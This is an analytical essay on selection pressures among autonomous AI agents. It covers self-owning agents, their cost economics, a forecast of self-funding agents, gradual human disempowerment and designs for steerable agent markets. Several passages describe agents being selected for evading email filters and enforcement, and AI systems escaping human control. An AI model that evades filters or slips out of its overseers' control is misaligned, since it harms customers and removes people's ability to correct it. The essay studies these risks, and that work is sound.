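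Müller and colleagues, two biologists and an AI researcher, think that even breeding can go wrong. Breeders of complex AI systems have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to detect. If an agent fails catastrophically once in 10,000 jobs, a developer who tests it on 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. The three researchers also argue that a company might select for docility while its customers select for something else, such as attracting attention or evading filters.

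In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that a choice made by many people is still a human choice. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and they produced many varieties because they wanted different things. This seems right, but customers can each choose sensibly and still keep an agent that is no longer the best one. Suppose a company's agent is worth $100 a month and a competitor's is worth $120, but moving the records and permissions would cost $400. Switching pays only if the company expects to use the new agent for more than 20 months, so the older agent may stay in use because of the switching cost. This is selection for persistence, and it can happen in an ordinary market where every agent has an owner.

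The sponsor of such an agent can still cancel it if it becomes bad enough. An agent with no sponsor would need only enough money to keep running, and $100 from someone who paid a misleading invoice would keep it running for as long as $100 from a satisfied customer. Selection would favour useful work only to the extent that customers, platforms and courts made dishonest work less profitable.

Imperfect enforcement also favours the agents that are best at evading it. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria to multiply. If an email filter catches most of the pushy agents, those that get through will be the ones whose messages look most like ordinary mail, and later agents will resemble them. Boudry accepts this and thinks some AI systems will probably escape human control at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer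 viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

### Can an agent without an owner charge less?

Self-owning agents might also spread by undercutting their competitors. Suppose a job costs $1.00 to do, including failed attempts. An agent with no owner can charge $1.00 and keep operating. A rival whose owner wants a 20% markup has to charge $1.20 and will lose every customer who cares only about price. On this argument, competition would eliminate the surplus that owners want to keep.

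The argument assumes that both agents have the same costs. The owned agent can match the $1.00 price if its costs are about 17% lower. If computing makes up 60% of the cost, a 28% discount on computing would be enough, and a company that buys for thousands of agents might get that discount. The company can also borrow at lower interest rates, because a lender can take it to court.

As with the energy reports, customers may also pay more for a seller they can sue. Suppose 2% of these jobs contain an error that costs the customer $30. The $1.00 job then costs the customer $1.60 on average. A seller that has to compensate customers might spend 5 cents per job on checks that reduce the error rate to 0.2%. Compensation would add an average of 6 cents, bringing its cost to $1.11. It could then add 20% and charge $1.33. The agent without an owner could make the same checks, but it would pay for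 them without bearing the losses they prevent. Customers would have less reason to trust it unless it had built a good reputation.

The owner's 20% is also unlikely to last. If anyone can start an agent that does this job, people will keep starting them until the profit is no better than they could get elsewhere. If owners end up accepting 2%, an agent that gives up the surplus can undercut them by only 2 cents.

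An agent that used this advantage would have no profit margin to cover bad months. Suppose it does 1,000 jobs a month, charges its cost of $1 per job, has $300 in reserve, and is equally likely to gain or lose $100 each month. It has a 39% chance of running out of money within a year and about a 70% chance within five years. If it instead charges $1.02 per job, and gains $100 in 60% of months and loses $100 in the rest, it gains $20 a month on average and has about a 30% chance of ever running out.

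Selection would therefore remove the agents that charged $1.00 and leave those that charged about as much as their owned rivals. Agents might not be able to charge even $1.02 for long, because new agents could sell below cost until their starting money ran out. Owned agents would cope better with this, because a company with 100 agents can cover one agent's bad month with the others' profits, while a self-owning agent has to rely on its own savings or find a lender.

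### A forecast for late 2027

A forecast from February 2026 estimated that self-funding agents could become viable from late 2027. It measures a task by how long a person would need for it, and starts from the length of task that an agent completes half the time. That length was about five hours and had been doubling every seven months, so it would reach 40 hours in November 2027. The chance of completing a task that takes $t$ hours is then

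$$P = 0.5^{(t/40)^{0.7}}$$

where the 0.7 means that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The forecast treats setting up a business as a 160-hour task, which gives a 16% chance of success. If an agent could try ten times, at least one attempt would succeed 83% of the time.

The 83% figure is right only if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. The agents in Andon Labs' trial opened their businesses but found too few customers, and nine more attempts at the same businesses would probably have had the same problem.

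The forecast also depends on who checks the work. Once established, the agent would do jobs that take a person 40 hours and cost $6,000. It would succeed half the time, and a second AI would catch 45% of its failures before delivery. The 45% figure rests on a guess about how often the two AIs would make the same mistakes, which, according to the forecast, nobody has measured. Even if the figure is right, more than a third of the work customers received would be faulty.

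When a company supervises an agent, the forecast assumes that a person spends a fifth of the job's length checking each attempt. The self-funding agent pays for no human checking, so its customers would have to do it. They would receive 1.55 deliveries for every good one, and each check would cost them $150 an hour. The forecast expects computing to cost 50 cents a step by then, or $3,200 per good job. What remains of the $6,000 depends on how long the checks take:

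| Checking time, as a share of the job | Customers' checking per good job | Agent's computing per good job | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $930 | $3,200 | $1,870 |
| 20% | $1,860 | $3,200 | $940 |
| 30% | $2,790 | $3,200 | $10 |

With the forecast's own 20%, the agent could charge at most $4,140 for a good job and would make $940, before paying for the second AI or for finding customers. With 30%, it would make almost nothing. The forecast gives a much higher profit, $2 million to $3 million a year, because it uses a computing cost of about $700 per attempt instead of $1,600 and leaves out the customers' checking.

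Better models would change these results considerably. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, about $2,950 would remain at the 20% rate. Some work is also cheap to check, such as software that comes with automatic tests. But companies could use the same models, tests and second AI, so this progress would make it easier for an agent to cover its costs without making it an advantage to have no owner.

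### Delegation that adds up

Competition could weaken human control even if every agent had an owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to provide schools and political rights. If AI systems replaced people in these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people.

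This can happen even if every decision is sensible for the company making it. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 with an agent that costs $20,000. The company saves $30,000. The clerk has less money to spend and less bargaining power, but the company loses almost nothing as a result. A competitor that keeps its clerk has higher costs and may have to switch to an agent too. The companies that save the most can then use some of the money to lobby against rules that would slow them down.

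Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Who receives the money depends on who owns the agents. In the clerk's case, the $30,000 goes to the company's shareholders, who are people, though probably richer than the clerk. If self-owning agents did much of the work, the money for it would not go to people at all. Kulveit and colleagues mention this possibility only briefly, and their argument doesn't depend on it. If owners can't follow what their agents are doing, the agents may make most of the decisions, and so hold what Aghion and Tirole would call real authority, even while the owners collect the profits.

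*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Commercial incentives also limit how much companies will delegate to agents, because checking their work saves money when a mistake would be expensive enough. But companies have no similar reason to keep a person involved in thousands of small, safe decisions, even if people's influence over the economy depends on that involvement.

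### Markets designed to stay steerable

The people who write a market's rules can change which agents competition favours. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify markets between agents by whether they were designed or emerged by accident, and by how easily money and economic shocks can pass between them and the human economy. They think we are heading for a market that nobody designed and that is closely tied to the human economy, so a crash among agents could quickly hurt everyone else.

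One proposed alternative is a separate currency for agents. Suppose two people's agents want the same hotel room. One agent gives up the room, the other pays it in this currency, and the agent that gave up the room spends the money on something its user cares about more. Regulators could watch the points where people exchange the currency for dollars, which would make it harder for a crash to spread. The separation could never be complete, because a market that exchanged nothing with the human economy would be useless.

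They also discuss auctions that share out resources fairly, markets that direct agents towards public goals such as scientific research, and credentials that let others verify who they are dealing with. A marketplace could require a credential that names a responsible person or company. An agent without one could not sell there, however cheap or useful it was. Rana and Singh would go further and forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own, which would rule out automatons as Conway Research designed them.

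Tomašev and colleagues warn that no single company or government controls how permeable the market is. Suppose ten marketplaces all require credentials. If one dropped the requirement, it would collect $1 million in extra fees, and the agents it let in would cause $5 million of harm, spread evenly across all ten. That marketplace would bear only $500,000 of the harm and gain $500,000 overall, while the other nine would together lose $4.5 million. Each of the others would have the same incentive, so the requirement would probably last only if a regulator enforced it or the marketplaces could penalise any that dropped it.
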